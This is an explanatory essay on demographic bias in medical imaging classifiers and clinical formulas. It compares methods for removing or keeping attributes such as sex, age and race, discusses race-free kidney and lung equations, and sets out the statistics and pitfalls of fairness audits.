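The proof doesn't apply outside the training hospital, because the patients are different. Yang and colleagues' results at outside hospitals resemble the one case in which Jones and colleagues found a benefit, since X-rays reveal these attributes clearly and scans look different from one hospital to another. But nobody has shown that this explains Yang and colleagues' results. Jones and colleagues knew which bias they had added but tested on images from the same collections, while Yang and colleagues used real outside hospitals, where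 the images, the patients and the prevalence of disease all differed at once. To settle the question, a study would have to report each group's missed cases and false alarms at an outside hospital, with and without removal, and identify what had changed between the hospitals.

### A test on skin lesions

Skin images should be a hard case for removal, because they reveal a patient's sex less clearly than X-rays do. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026), Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues trained networks to tell malignant lesions from benign ones, using seven training sets whose patients ranged from all men to all women. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training to remove information about sex, and a "reinforcing" method that instead trains the network to predict sex as well as cancer. They ran each combination of method and training set five times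 and tested on equal numbers of men and women.

With all or mostly male training data, the networks did better on men, and neither alternative method changed that much. According to the paper's summary, adversarial training narrowed gaps with both balanced and mostly female data, but the detailed results show a benefit only with mostly female data. Even that benefit is doubtful, because the ordinary network already did about equally well for both sexes when most of the training patients were women. It did better on women only when trained on women alone. Adversarial training and the reinforcing method both eliminated that difference, but adversarial training can't have done so by removing sex, because an adversary can't learn to predict sex from data on women alone. Differences between the ordinary and adversarial networks could also come from the different software they ran on.

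The study is more informative about the make-up of the training data. Balancing the numbers of men and women was enough to make an ordinary network perform about equally well for both, but balancing ages didn't even out performance across age groups. Whether the training patients were mostly young, mostly old or evenly spread, the networks did best on patients aged 50 or under and generally did worse on older patients. Raumanns and colleagues suspect that wrinkles and changes in pigment hide the signs of cancer in older skin. If so, neither balancing the training data nor removing age from the model would recover those signs.

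The pattern changed again when the researchers tested the same networks on smartphone photographs from Brazil and on images from Italy taken with a dermatoscope, the magnifying instrument used for the training images. Performance fell on both sets, and fell more on the smartphone photographs. Adversarial networks trained mostly on women now did better on women than on men, which they had not done on the original data. The researchers ran no significance tests, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the results give no sign that removal makes fairness more stable in skin images.

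### Changing the training data or the weights

A developer can aim for more equal errors without trying to hide the attribute. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Sun, Li and Sun, 2026) compared both approaches on 34,809 test images from CheXpert. Sun and colleagues divided patients into eight groups by sex, age (under or over 60) and ethnicity (White or non-White), and averaged the results over the same four labels that Yang and colleagues used.

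| Training method | AUROC | Equalized-odds gap (points) | Accuracy of a probe for sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.838 | 15.4 | 86.2% |
| Resampling | 0.831 | 14.3 | 85.8% |
| GroupDRO | 0.821 | 12.4 | 85.6% |
| DANN | 0.818 | 15.7 | 86.0% |
| FairREAD | 0.821 | 19.4 | not reported |
| New method from Sun and colleagues | 0.834 | 10.9 | 82.5% |

GroupDRO narrowed the gap but DANN did not, and both lowered AUROC by about 0.02. The probe could still predict sex after DANN, so DANN's result is poor evidence about what successful removal would do. FairREAD, which removes the attributes from the image's embedding and then adds the recorded ones back, widened the gap.

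The new method separates disease from demographic information within each diagnosis. It also pulls together the embeddings of patients from different groups who have the same diagnosis and a similar-looking form of it. Neither part achieved much alone, with a gap of 14.3 points for separation only and 17.7 for alignment only. The combined method narrowed the gap by almost a third, although a probe could still identify sex in most cases. The paper gives no margins of error for the gaps and no results from other hospitals, the setting in which Yang and colleagues found DANN at its best.

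Resampling and GroupDRO can only make more use of the patients already in the dataset. If it contains few elderly Asian women, showing the model the same scans more often adds no new examples. Image generators might fill such gaps. Raumanns and colleagues cite 2024 work by Ktena and colleagues, who reported that artificial images made classifiers fairer in pathology, chest X-rays and dermatology.

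In *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* (2026), Rehman, Chen and colleagues adapted a general image generator to produce about 84,000 chest X-rays, 6,000 for each label. As they raised the share of artificial images in the training data from 0% to 100%, one network's AUROC rose from 0.911 to 0.932. The difference in AUROC between men and women fell from 0.030 to 0.003, and their measure of the gaps between racial groups fell from 0.062 to 0.010.

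A method that improves both accuracy and fairness would avoid levelling down, but these figures need confirmation. In the paper's main comparison, the same type of network never scored above 0.858 on real X-rays, so it is unclear which test images produced AUROCs above 0.9. If they included artificial images, the gaps may be a poor guide to those among real patients. Only about a tenth of the artificial images came with demographic information, so better representation of small groups does not fully explain the improvement. Rehman and colleagues report no gaps between groups at a hospital not used in training.

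### Different cut-offs for different groups

The simplest alternative is to keep the network unchanged and adjust only the score at which the hospital flags a patient. In 2016, Hardt and colleagues proposed using a different cut-off for each group, and Parikh and colleagues suggest doing this when the embeddings don't need to match. Equal error rates at one cut-off are a much weaker requirement than equal distributions of embeddings, so a developer who needs only equal error rates has no reason to match the embeddings.

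Suppose healthy patients' scores average 0 in both groups, while ill patients' scores average 1.5 in group A and 1.0 in group B, where the disease is harder to see. Each of these four sets of scores is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| | Missed in A | Missed in B | False alarms in A | False alarms in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 0.75 for everyone | 23% | 40% | 23% | 23% |
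| Cut-off of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B | 23% | 23% | 23% | 40% |

Lowering the cut-off for group B eliminates the underdiagnosis gap without harming anyone in group A, but it gives healthy patients in group B a higher rate of false alarms than healthy patients in group A. This is easier to justify when a false alarm leads to a second X-ray than when it leads to a biopsy, which is a greater burden. Changing the cut-off can't make the disease easier to see in group B, so making both error rates equal would require worse decisions for group A.

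Cut-offs chosen at one hospital, like fairness methods tuned there, may be wrong for another. But a hospital can reset the cut-offs using a sample of its own diagnosed patients, without retraining the network or accessing its embeddings. Group-specific cut-offs do require the hospital to know each patient's group and to act on it openly, unlike Lotter's calibration for technical differences between X-rays.

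## When should a clinical model keep the attribute?

Group-specific cut-offs use a patient's group only at the last step. A developer could instead give the group to the model as an input, as doctors already do with age and sex. To estimate how well the kidneys filter blood, for example, doctors measure creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle. For a man with more than 0.9 mg of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the current US formula is

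eGFR = 142 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age,

where eGFR stands for estimated glomerular filtration rate. For a woman with more than 0.7 mg, the formula replaces 0.9 with 0.7 and multiplies the result by 1.012. At age 60 and a creatinine of 1.2, a man's eGFR is 69 and a woman's is 52. A value that stays below 60 indicates chronic kidney disease. Women have less muscle on average, so the same creatinine level points to weaker kidneys. A formula that ignored sex and came mostly from men's data would call this woman healthy.

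The same can happen to a network that can't tell two groups apart, because it learns a single rule that mostly fits the group with more patients. Supplying the attribute helps most when the network can't easily infer it from the other data. A network can infer sex from a chest X-ray, so supplying sex adds little information, but it lets the developer control how the network uses it.

### Taking the attributes out and putting them back

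FairREAD, the method from Gao and colleagues that separates demographic information from the image embedding, is built around this kind of control. After the separation, a small network turns the patient's recorded sex, race and age group into two lists of numbers, s and m. FairREAD then computes

new embedding = z × Q(s × P(z) + m),

where z is the image embedding, P shortens it, Q restores its length, and the multiplications are number by number. The attributes therefore change how much each image feature counts. A given heart width could count for more in a patient under 60 than in an older one, for example.

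FairREAD also sets a cut-off for each of eight groups, defined by sex, age (under 60 or not) and race (White or non-White). It picks the cut-off at which the share of ill patients flagged is closest to the share of healthy patients cleared. Gao and colleagues gave the competing methods the same kind of cut-offs. These are the averages for cardiomegaly, effusion, pneumonia and fracture in CheXpert:

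| Method | AUROC | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.819 | 0.168 |
| Separation without putting the attributes back | 0.788 | 0.162 |
| Adversary applied to the embedding | 0.791 | 0.154 |
| Adversary applied to the final score | 0.820 | 0.173 |
| Separate rescaling for each group inside the network | 0.826 | 0.141 |
| FairREAD | 0.839 | 0.129 |

The two methods that only removed information from the embedding lowered AUROC by about 0.03, while the two that used the patient's group raised it. Using the patient's group may account for much of FairREAD's gain, since separate rescaling achieved a good part of it without removing anything. FairREAD was not compared with an ordinary network that takes the attributes as extra inputs, which would have been the most useful comparison.

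The researchers also excluded some patients to widen the differences in prevalence between groups to about 16 percentage points for cardiomegaly and effusion and 10 for the other two. Wider differences make the attributes more useful for prediction if the same differences exist among the test patients, so FairREAD might help less in an ordinary hospital.

FairREAD's gap depends heavily on the rule for choosing cut-offs. With another common rule, the gap was 0.176, larger than the ordinary network's in the table. This might help explain why Sun and colleagues found that FairREAD widened the gap.

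On X-rays from Boston, FairREAD still had smaller gaps than ordinary training, at 0.378 against 0.471 for cardiomegaly and 0.166 against 0.304 for effusion. But its gaps there were two to three times as large as on CheXpert. The results also don't show how FairREAD performs for small racial groups, which the researchers merged into "non-White". Their data included only 31 samples from Native American patients, four of them in the test set.

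### A separate expert for each group

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, train a network to encode the attribute. Their method, FairSDE, reverses adversarial training by rewarding the backbone when a second predictor can identify the patient's group. It also learns a central point for each combination of group and diagnosis, and pulls each patient's embedding towards the matching point and away from the others. Each group then gets its own prediction layer, which together with the embedding forms that group's "expert".

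An expert for a small group may have too few patients to learn from. FairSDE therefore also trains an ordinary model on everyone, compares the two on patients set aside for validation, and gives each group whichever model did better. An alternative rule chooses the combination of models that minimises

Δ − λ × (average performance),

where Δ is the largest gap between groups and λ sets the weight on performance. It considers only combinations in which every group does at least as well as under the ordinary model.

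Tan and colleagues tested FairSDE on skin images (HAM10000), chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) and eye scans for glaucoma (Harvard-GF), and averaged three runs. Each cell gives the result for ordinary training and then for FairSDE:

| Dataset | Attribute | AUROC of the worst-served group | Gap in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | Sex | 0.828 → 0.835 | 0.028 → 0.027 |
| HAM10000 | Age | 0.751 → 0.760 | 0.131 → 0.122 |
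| MIMIC-CXR | Sex | 0.815 → 0.819 | 0.015 → 0.013 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Race | 0.817 → 0.822 | 0.004 → 0.003 |
| Harvard-GF | Sex | 0.805 → 0.812 | 0.024 → 0.018 |
| Harvard-GF | Race | 0.781 → 0.786 | 0.066 → 0.061 |

Of the nine methods compared, only FairSDE improved on ordinary training in every row of the comparison, but its gains were small. The worst-served group never gained more than 0.009, and most of the age gap in skin images remained. A simpler design, with separate prediction layers on an ordinary embedding, did better than FairSDE for both sexes on Harvard-GF, where the groups are about the same size. On the skin images, where the groups are less balanced, the simpler design did worse than ordinary training.

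The guarantee of no harm applies only to the validation patients. In one run on Harvard-GF, the first rule assigned a group an expert that scored 0.837 on the test patients, compared with 0.838 for the ordinary model. That difference is trivial, but it could be larger at a new hospital. Tan and colleagues warn that the selection may fail if patients differ much from those used for validation.

"No harm" also means only that no group does worse than under the ordinary model. In another run, the second rule gave one sex the ordinary model, with an AUROC of 0.820, although the expert model for that sex scored 0.831. This nearly closed the gap with the other sex, which had an AUROC of 0.822. The result met the no-harm rule, but it was levelling down, because patients of the first sex lost a better model that was already available and nobody else benefited.

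### Why race is different

Both methods treat race as an attribute like age or sex. But race is a social category, and according to *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, a brief from the US health policy organisation KFF, it correlates poorly with genetic ancestry. Race can also be a proxy for exposure to pollution, poor nutrition or lack of medical care. A formula that treats the effects of these conditions as normal for a racial group makes those effects harder to notice and treat.

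Medicine has tested this argument by removing race from clinical formulas. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes how a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools. The formulas for kidney and lung function are the best-studied examples.

### Kidney function

The kidney formula that US hospitals commonly used before 2021 multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.159. The multiplier was meant to correct for influences on creatinine other than kidney function, as *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* explains. The idea of adjusting for race dates from a 1999 formula that relied on a false theory about creatinine and on studies with few Black patients, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026).

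For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.8, the old formula gives an eGFR of 20.2 if he is Black and 17.4 if he is not. The difference matters because US patients not yet on dialysis start to build up waiting time for a transplant only once their eGFR falls to about 20. The 2021 formula, refitted without race, gives 18.5 either way. It therefore makes Black patients' kidney function look worse than the old formula did, and other patients' look better.

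*Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications* estimates that the new formula changed the disease stage of more than 5 million US adults. The share with an eGFR below 60 rose from 7.1% to 9.9% among Black adults and fell from 7.5% to 5.9% among other adults.

*Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, an English study of people with moderate kidney disease, compared several formulas for estimating kidney function with direct measurements. Removing the race multiplier did not significantly reduce accuracy in Black people, but the 2021 creatinine formula was still less accurate for them than for White people. The study found no such difference for formulas that also used cystatin C, another substance in the blood, so a better measurement can apparently replace the race multiplier.

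In a study of more than half a million patients at Stanford, the new eGFR formula lowered Black patients' estimates but did not change how often doctors referred them to kidney specialists, according to Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms* (2024). The study's lead author, Marika Cusick, points out in Stanford FSI's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* that doctors don't base decisions on eGFR alone.

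Compensating patients for past errors had a clearer effect. The US transplant network banned race-based formulas in July 2022, and in January 2023 it began requiring hospitals to credit Black candidates with the waiting time they had lost (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*). By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received a median credit of 1.7 years, according to HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026), which reports on a study by Khazanchi and colleagues. They found that the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, while the rate for other candidates did not change significantly. Both rates then declined at the same pace, so Black candidates kept their relative gain. The study compared rates before and after the policy,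 so other changes at the time could have contributed.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that fewer than a third of Black candidates received credit. Some had never had a kidney test before their kidneys failed, and others couldn't prove their claim because records were missing. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 104 of 274 eligible patients at one hospital lacked the necessary laboratory results.

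The change is also incomplete. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) describes uneven adoption of the new formula across health systems. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and US pharmacy organisations were still urging clinicians to use race-free estimates in medication decisions.

### Lung function

Lung tests compare how much air a patient can blow out in one second with the amount expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Formulas from 2012 also took race into account. *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* applied the formulas for White and Black people to the same group of Black Americans. The expected volume averaged 3.5 litres with the White formula and 3.0 litres with the Black formula. Doctors often treat a result below 80% of the expected volume as abnormal, and someone who blows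 out 2.7 litres reaches 77% of the first average but 90% of the second. Under the White formula, 36.9% of the participants counted as impaired, compared with 9.3% under the Black formula.

Neither percentage shows how many people were ill. The 2012 formulas based their standard for normal on people who seemed healthy, so if many Black participants had breathed polluted air as children, the damage would have become part of that standard. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* describes such causes as more plausible than innate differences between races.

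In 2022 researchers introduced a single formula for interpreting lung function in patients of all races. When *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* applied it to existing test results, 22.8% of Black patients moved to a more severe category and 19.3% of White patients moved to a less severe one. Hardly anyone in either group moved in the opposite direction.

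*Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* summarises evidence that low lung function carries a similar risk of death whatever a patient's race, and that adjusting for race does not improve predictions of clinical events. The American Thoracic Society recommended a single race-neutral formula in April 2023.

Being classed as more severely ill can harm a patient as well as help. A Black patient may get treatment earlier or qualify for disability pay, but the same result can disqualify a firefighter or make a surgeon less willing to remove a lung tumour. Fewer missed cases among Black patients will probably also mean more false alarms, while White patients will probably have more missed cases and fewer false alarms.

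### A number in a formula and a pattern in a network

The kidney multiplier was a single number that anyone could read. Researchers could work out in advance whose diagnosis would change without it, and hospitals could recalculate old results and restore the waiting time patients had lost. Deleting it also worked, because the remaining inputs, age, sex and creatinine, reveal little about race.

A network that infers race from an X-ray has no single number for race that a hospital could delete, so the hospital can't calculate what a past patient's score would have been without race. Retraining the network after removing information about race produces a different model, whose scores may have changed for other reasons too.

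If a model takes race as a stated input, auditors can estimate something like a race term from its answers. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) does this with language models, some of which had earlier repeated the abandoned race-based kidney formulas. The researchers asked the models to estimate kidney function for simulated patients described by age, sex, creatinine and race, then fitted the standard kidney formula to the answers. A race multiplier different from 1 would show that the models still adjusted for race. The same test won't work on a model that reads X-rays, because an X-ray doesn't state the patient's race.

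This is a reason to supply the attribute explicitly, as FairREAD is designed to do, rather than let the network infer it from the image. But the network may still infer it, so the developer has to probe the image embedding for the attribute.

### When each argument holds

The case for keeping an attribute is good when its effect has a known reason that applies wherever the model will be used, and when including it makes predictions more accurate for the groups concerned. Sex in the kidney formula meets both conditions. Researchers can explain its effect by muscle mass and check the formula against measured kidney function rather than against past diagnoses, which may be biased. Age often meets them too, although a model can still use it as a shortcut, as the effusion experiments showed.

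There is a good case for removing the attribute when it stands in for something a hospital could measure directly, when the labels or the standard of normality reflect past inequity, or when predictions are just as accurate without it. Race in the lung formulas probably met the second condition and clearly met the third. Cystatin C is an example of the first, where a better measurement can replace the attribute.

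Race can still be useful for estimating risk. Suppose a disease is more common among Black patients at a hospital because more of them live near a source of pollution. A screening model without race or address would underestimate their risk, so some would miss a test they needed. Including race would lead to more care for these patients, whereas in the kidney and lung formulas it made disease look milder. Address or measured exposure would be better than race, because either would also identify White patients who live near the pollution and spare Black patients who live elsewhere unnecessary tests.

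## What does a measured gap between groups establish?

A hospital needs to know how well a model works for each group of patients, whether the developer removes an attribute or keeps it. The usual check is an outcome audit, which compares the model's error rates, calibration or decisions across groups. The auditor needs only the model's outputs and each patient's diagnosis and group, so a hospital can audit a product without knowing how it works internally. A gap is easy to calculate, but it can have many causes, some unrelated to the model.

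### Choosing what to compare

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a network to detect cardiomegaly and tested it on 22,281 X-rays from an extended version of CheXpert. These are some of their results, with 95% margins of error for missed disease:

| Group | Images | Ill patients missed | Healthy patients flagged | AUROC |
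|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 13,134 | 52% ± 2 | 6% | 0.86 |
| Women | 9,127 | 54% ± 3 | 7% | 0.85 |
| White patients | 12,635 | 57% ± 2 | 6% | 0.85 |
| Black patients | 1,164 | 40% ± 6 | 11% | 0.86 |
| X-rayed from the front | 16,032 | 54% ± 2 | 6% | 0.85 |
| X-rayed from behind | 2,960 | 41% ± 5 | 7% | 0.90 |

The network missed far more disease in White patients than in Black patients, but it gave more false alarms to healthy Black patients than to healthy White patients. Its AUROC was about the same for both groups, meaning that it ranked patients about equally well within each, but the shared cut-off flagged a larger share of Black patients. An auditor could therefore report that the network served Black patients better based on missed disease, worse based on false alarms, or equally well based on AUROC.

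The choice of measure should depend on how the hospital will use the model's output. For an alarm that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) recommends comparing missed cases at a fixed alarm rate. Missed cases matter most because each hour's delay in treating septic shock is associated with a drop in survival of about 7.6%. The alarm rate needs to be fixed because any model can miss fewer cases by raising more alarms. False alarms deserve more weight in a model that predicts death in hospital, since one could prompt a premature conversation with the family about the goals of treatment.

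The size of a gap also depends on the cut-off. In the earlier example where the disease was harder to see in group B, lowering the cut-off from 0.75 to −0.5 for everyone would shrink the gap in missed cases from 17 points to about 4. But the model would be no better at telling ill patients from healthy ones, and 69% of healthy patients would get false alarms. The auditor should use the cut-off that the hospital uses.

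Other groupings may matter more than demographic ones. Sex made almost no difference to the share of enlarged hearts the network missed, but the direction of the X-ray beam made a difference of 13 percentage points. An X-ray taken from the front magnifies the heart, which makes its size harder to judge. Bissoto and colleagues also used a clustering program to sort the images into 15 groups, and the share of disease missed ranged from 2% to 90% across them. Some of that spread arises because the program sorted partly by the network's own predictions, so a group made up mostly of flagged images will have few misses and many false alarms.

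Finally, the auditor needs a reference standard, a record of who was really ill. Most CheXpert labels come from software that reads radiologists' reports, and it makes mistakes. These mistakes can produce a gap even when they are equally common in every group. In the running example, 30% of group A and 10% of group B are ill, and the classifier misses 20% of ill patients in both. Suppose the software labels 5% of healthy patients as ill, and the classifier flags these patients as often as other healthy patients. The classifier will then appear to miss 27% of ill patients in group A and 42% in group B, because mislabelled patients make up a larger share of those labelled ill in group B, where the disease is rarer.

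### How many ill patients does an audit need?

Suppose a model misses 20 of 100 ill patients in one group and 25 of 100 in another. The 95% margin of error for the gap is

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80/100 + 0.25 × 0.75/100) = 0.116,

so the gap is 5 points, give or take about 12. The second group might really be 17 points worse off, or 7 points better off. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point gap at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs

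n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75)/0.05² ≈ 1,090

ill patients in each group. If a tenth of patients have the disease, that means 10,900 patients per group. If the smaller group makes up 5% of the hospital's patients, the auditor has to collect about 218,000 records. Extra patients from the larger group help only up to a point. Even with an unlimited number of them, the auditor would need about 590 ill patients from the smaller group.

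Roy and colleagues stress that a miss rate is calculated only from patients who have the disease. In the cardiomegaly audit, for example, the published rates imply that only about 240 of the 1,164 images from Black patients showed an enlarged heart, so the margin of error was 6 percentage points. In simulations of 16 diseases, Roy and colleagues found that the number of significant results for an attribute was only loosely related to the size of its gap (rank correlation 0.56). The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap the sample could have detected. Whether a gap is significant therefore depends partly on how much data there is for each group.

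The usual formula for the margin of error is unreliable in very small groups. If a model catches all 10 ill patients in a group, the formula gives a margin of zero, but a model that misses 26% of such patients would also catch all 10 about one time in 20. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem for a measure of how much similarly accurate models disagree about a group's patients. In simulations, the standard 95% intervals contained the true value 91.4% of the time in groups of 10 and 95.6% in groups of 200.

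Some audits end in a verdict, such as a pass if the gap is below 5 points. When the gap's confidence interval includes the limit, trivial changes can reverse the verdict. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) tested the same models under different numerical settings, such as arithmetic precision. The verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the interval included the limit, and in none of the other 43.

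Whether a model passes a fairness audit also depends on whether it is presumed fair or unfair at the start. Suppose a hospital requires a model to detect 80% of cases in every group, and in one group it detects 30 of 40. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 86%, so the data don't settle whether the model meets the requirement. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) contrasts an optimist, who presumes a model fair until the data show otherwise, with a pessimist, who presumes it unfair. The optimist would pass this model and the pessimist would fail it.

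### Many groups, many comparisons

An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level, between groups that don't differ, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the significance level by the number of comparisons, but the stricter threshold requires a larger sample. With 20 comparisons, the number of ill patients needed per group in the example rises from 1,090 to about 2,080.

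Auditing intersecting groups, such as Black women over 80, requires more comparisons, with fewer patients in each. Two sexes, five age bands and four racial groups make 40 combinations, which an auditor could pair in 780 ways. Pooling the combinations can hide a badly served group, but separating them can leave too few patients in each to detect a gap. In one experiment, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted the same gap in groups of different sizes. Its test detected the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120.

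When an audit finds no gap for a small group, they recommend calling the result unresolved and reporting the smallest gap the audit could have detected. The auditor can then collect more data or merge similar groups. If neither is possible, the auditor has to rely on other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how staff act on its output.

### Gaps that come from the mix of patients

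A large and statistically secure gap still doesn't show that a model uses the attribute. Suppose a model catches 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones, whatever the patient's group. In group A, 80% of ill patients have severe disease, and in group B only 40% do. The miss rates are

- group A: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%
- group B: 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 40% = 26%

The model does not use the group, and patients with equally severe disease have the same chance of detection. Yet ill patients in group B are more than twice as likely to go undetected. Showing that a model uses the attribute requires a different kind of experiment, such as the shortcut test that varies the encoding during training.

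If the hospital records severity, the auditor can adjust for it. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) does this by reweighting the whole population to match one group's mix of patients. In the example, the overall miss rate is 19% if the groups have equal numbers of ill patients. Reweighting the population so that 40% of cases are severe, as in group B, raises the miss rate to 26%. This is the same as group B's rate, so severity accounts for the whole gap.

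Pfohl and colleagues also show that even the best possible model will usually perform unequally when groups differ. The kind of inequality depends on the kind of difference. For the best model that neither receives the group nor can infer it, theory predicts:

| How the groups differ | Equal error rates? | Calibrated in each group? |
|---|---|---|
| The same findings mean the same risk, but are more common in one group | No | Yes |
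| The disease is more common in one group, but looks the same | Yes | No |
| The disease is equally common, but looks different | No | No |

If the model can tell the groups apart, it can be calibrated in all three cases, but its error rates may still differ between groups in any of them. Chest X-rays reveal a patient's sex almost perfectly, so a very good X-ray model may well have unequal error rates for men and women. Good calibration in both groups is some evidence for this explanation, though a poor model can be well calibrated too.

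Pfohl and colleagues warn that their reweighting method can't separate errors that no model could avoid from errors due to a poor fit. Perhaps the model in the example misses 40% of mild cases because it learned mostly from group A, where mild cases are rare. Better training data would then help both groups, but group B more, because it has three times as many mild cases per 100 ill patients. Severity would still explain the gap statistically, even though the developer could have prevented much of it.

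### Equal errors on biased labels

An audit can also miss a real gap. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients in each group are ill. Doctors diagnosed everyone in group A correctly but recorded 30 of the ill patients in group B as healthy. In each group, two models both detect 90% of the recorded cases and flag 5% of the truly healthy patients. One model misses all 30 patients the doctors missed, while the other detects 27 of them.

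| Model and group | Truly missed | Missed, by the records | False alarms, by the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the error, group A | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Repeats the error, group B | 37% | 10% | 5% |
| Corrects the error, group A | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Corrects the error, group B | 10% | 10% | 8% |

An auditor who trusts the records would find nothing wrong with the model that misses 37% of ill patients in group B, but would question the model that treats both groups alike, because it seems to raise too many false alarms in group B. Roy and colleagues give three explanations for an audit that finds no disparity: none exists, the auditor examined the wrong features, or the group was too small. Biased labels are a fourth explanation, and a larger sample would not expose them.

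### The dispute over underdiagnosis

Researchers have argued about these problems since *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reported that X-ray models underdiagnose disadvantaged patients. The team trained networks on MIMIC-CXR, on CheXpert, on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection, and on all three combined (707,626 images). They measured how often each network labelled patients who had a finding as "No Finding", using a single cut-off for everyone.

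In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in more than one of these groups. In the NIH data, the rate was highest among men and patients over 80. The researchers suggest that small numbers, or the NIH hospital's unusual way of selecting patients, may explain the difference.

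Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that the errors were selective rather than random. Random errors would make the network call more ill patients healthy and more healthy patients ill. Instead, the groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis. But a single cut-off produces the same pattern whenever one group's scores are lower overall, as they should be if fewer people in that group are ill. Some of the gaps also reversed when measured by the share of patients called healthy who were in fact ill. That share was lower for women than for men, and lower for younger patients than for older ones.

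The published confidence intervals don't settle whether a gap between groups is due to chance. They come from training each network five times and testing it on the same patients, so they reflect random variation in training but not in which patients ended up in the test set. For small groups, the variation from the choice of test patients can be much larger.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, object that the study could not distinguish between several causes of the gap. One is the mix of patients. In CheXpert, "No Finding" applies to 21% of Black women under 40 but 9% of older Black women. A network that learns this will classify more young women as healthy, even if every label is correct. Developers can correct for such differences by resampling the data or adjusting cut-offs.

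Underdiagnosis by doctors is harder to deal with because it makes the labels wrong, and the only sure remedy is to label the images again. It also undermines the audit, because Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues divided each dataset at random into training and test images, so any bias in the training labels is in the test labels too. The measured gaps are therefore reliable only if the labels are accurate, in which case the networks had no underdiagnosis to learn from them. The labels are also noisy. When other researchers compared CheXpert's automatic labels with radiologists' own, the F1 score for "No Finding" was as low as 0.76, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

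Mukherjee, Shen and Liu published a second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022). Seyyed-Kalantari's team replied to both critiques in *Nature Medicine* that year. The team had already conceded in its original paper that the labels might contain the same bias as the models.

Part of the disagreement is about what an audit is for. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues want equal underdiagnosis rates even if prevalence differs, because a patient wrongly sent home is harmed whatever the reason. Bernhardt and colleagues accept that the harm may be the same and don't claim that the models are fair. But they want to know the cause, and they are right that the remedy depends on it. The mix of patients seems to explain much of the racial gap, which almost disappeared in MIMIC-CXR when Glocker and colleagues, a team that included all three critics, balanced the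 test set by age and disease. But balancing a test set doesn't correct its labels, so it can't show whether doctors had underdiagnosed either group.

### Testing radiologists on the same images

Comparing a model with doctors can show whether a gap is avoidable. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for CheXzero, a vision-language model. Its first author also led the 2024 study of models trained in Boston. CheXzero learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports, without disease labels. To diagnose pneumonia, it calculates whether an image fits better with the sentence "The patient has pneumonia" or "The patient has no pneumonia".

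The researchers tested CheXzero and three radiologists on the same 666 CheXpert images, using reference labels from radiologists instead of software. The model, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94, matched or beat the radiologists at detecting an enlarged area around the heart, fluid around the lungs, and cloudy patches in the lungs. But the gaps between groups in how much disease it missed were larger than the radiologists' average gaps for sex, age and race, and were largest when sex and race were combined.

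Comparing a model with radiologists is a stronger design than auditing the model alone. If one group had milder disease, the radiologists would have found its cases harder too. Their errors were more equal across groups, so the images of the patients the model served worse can't simply have been unreadable. The better labels also remove some of the noise that Bernhardt and colleagues criticized.

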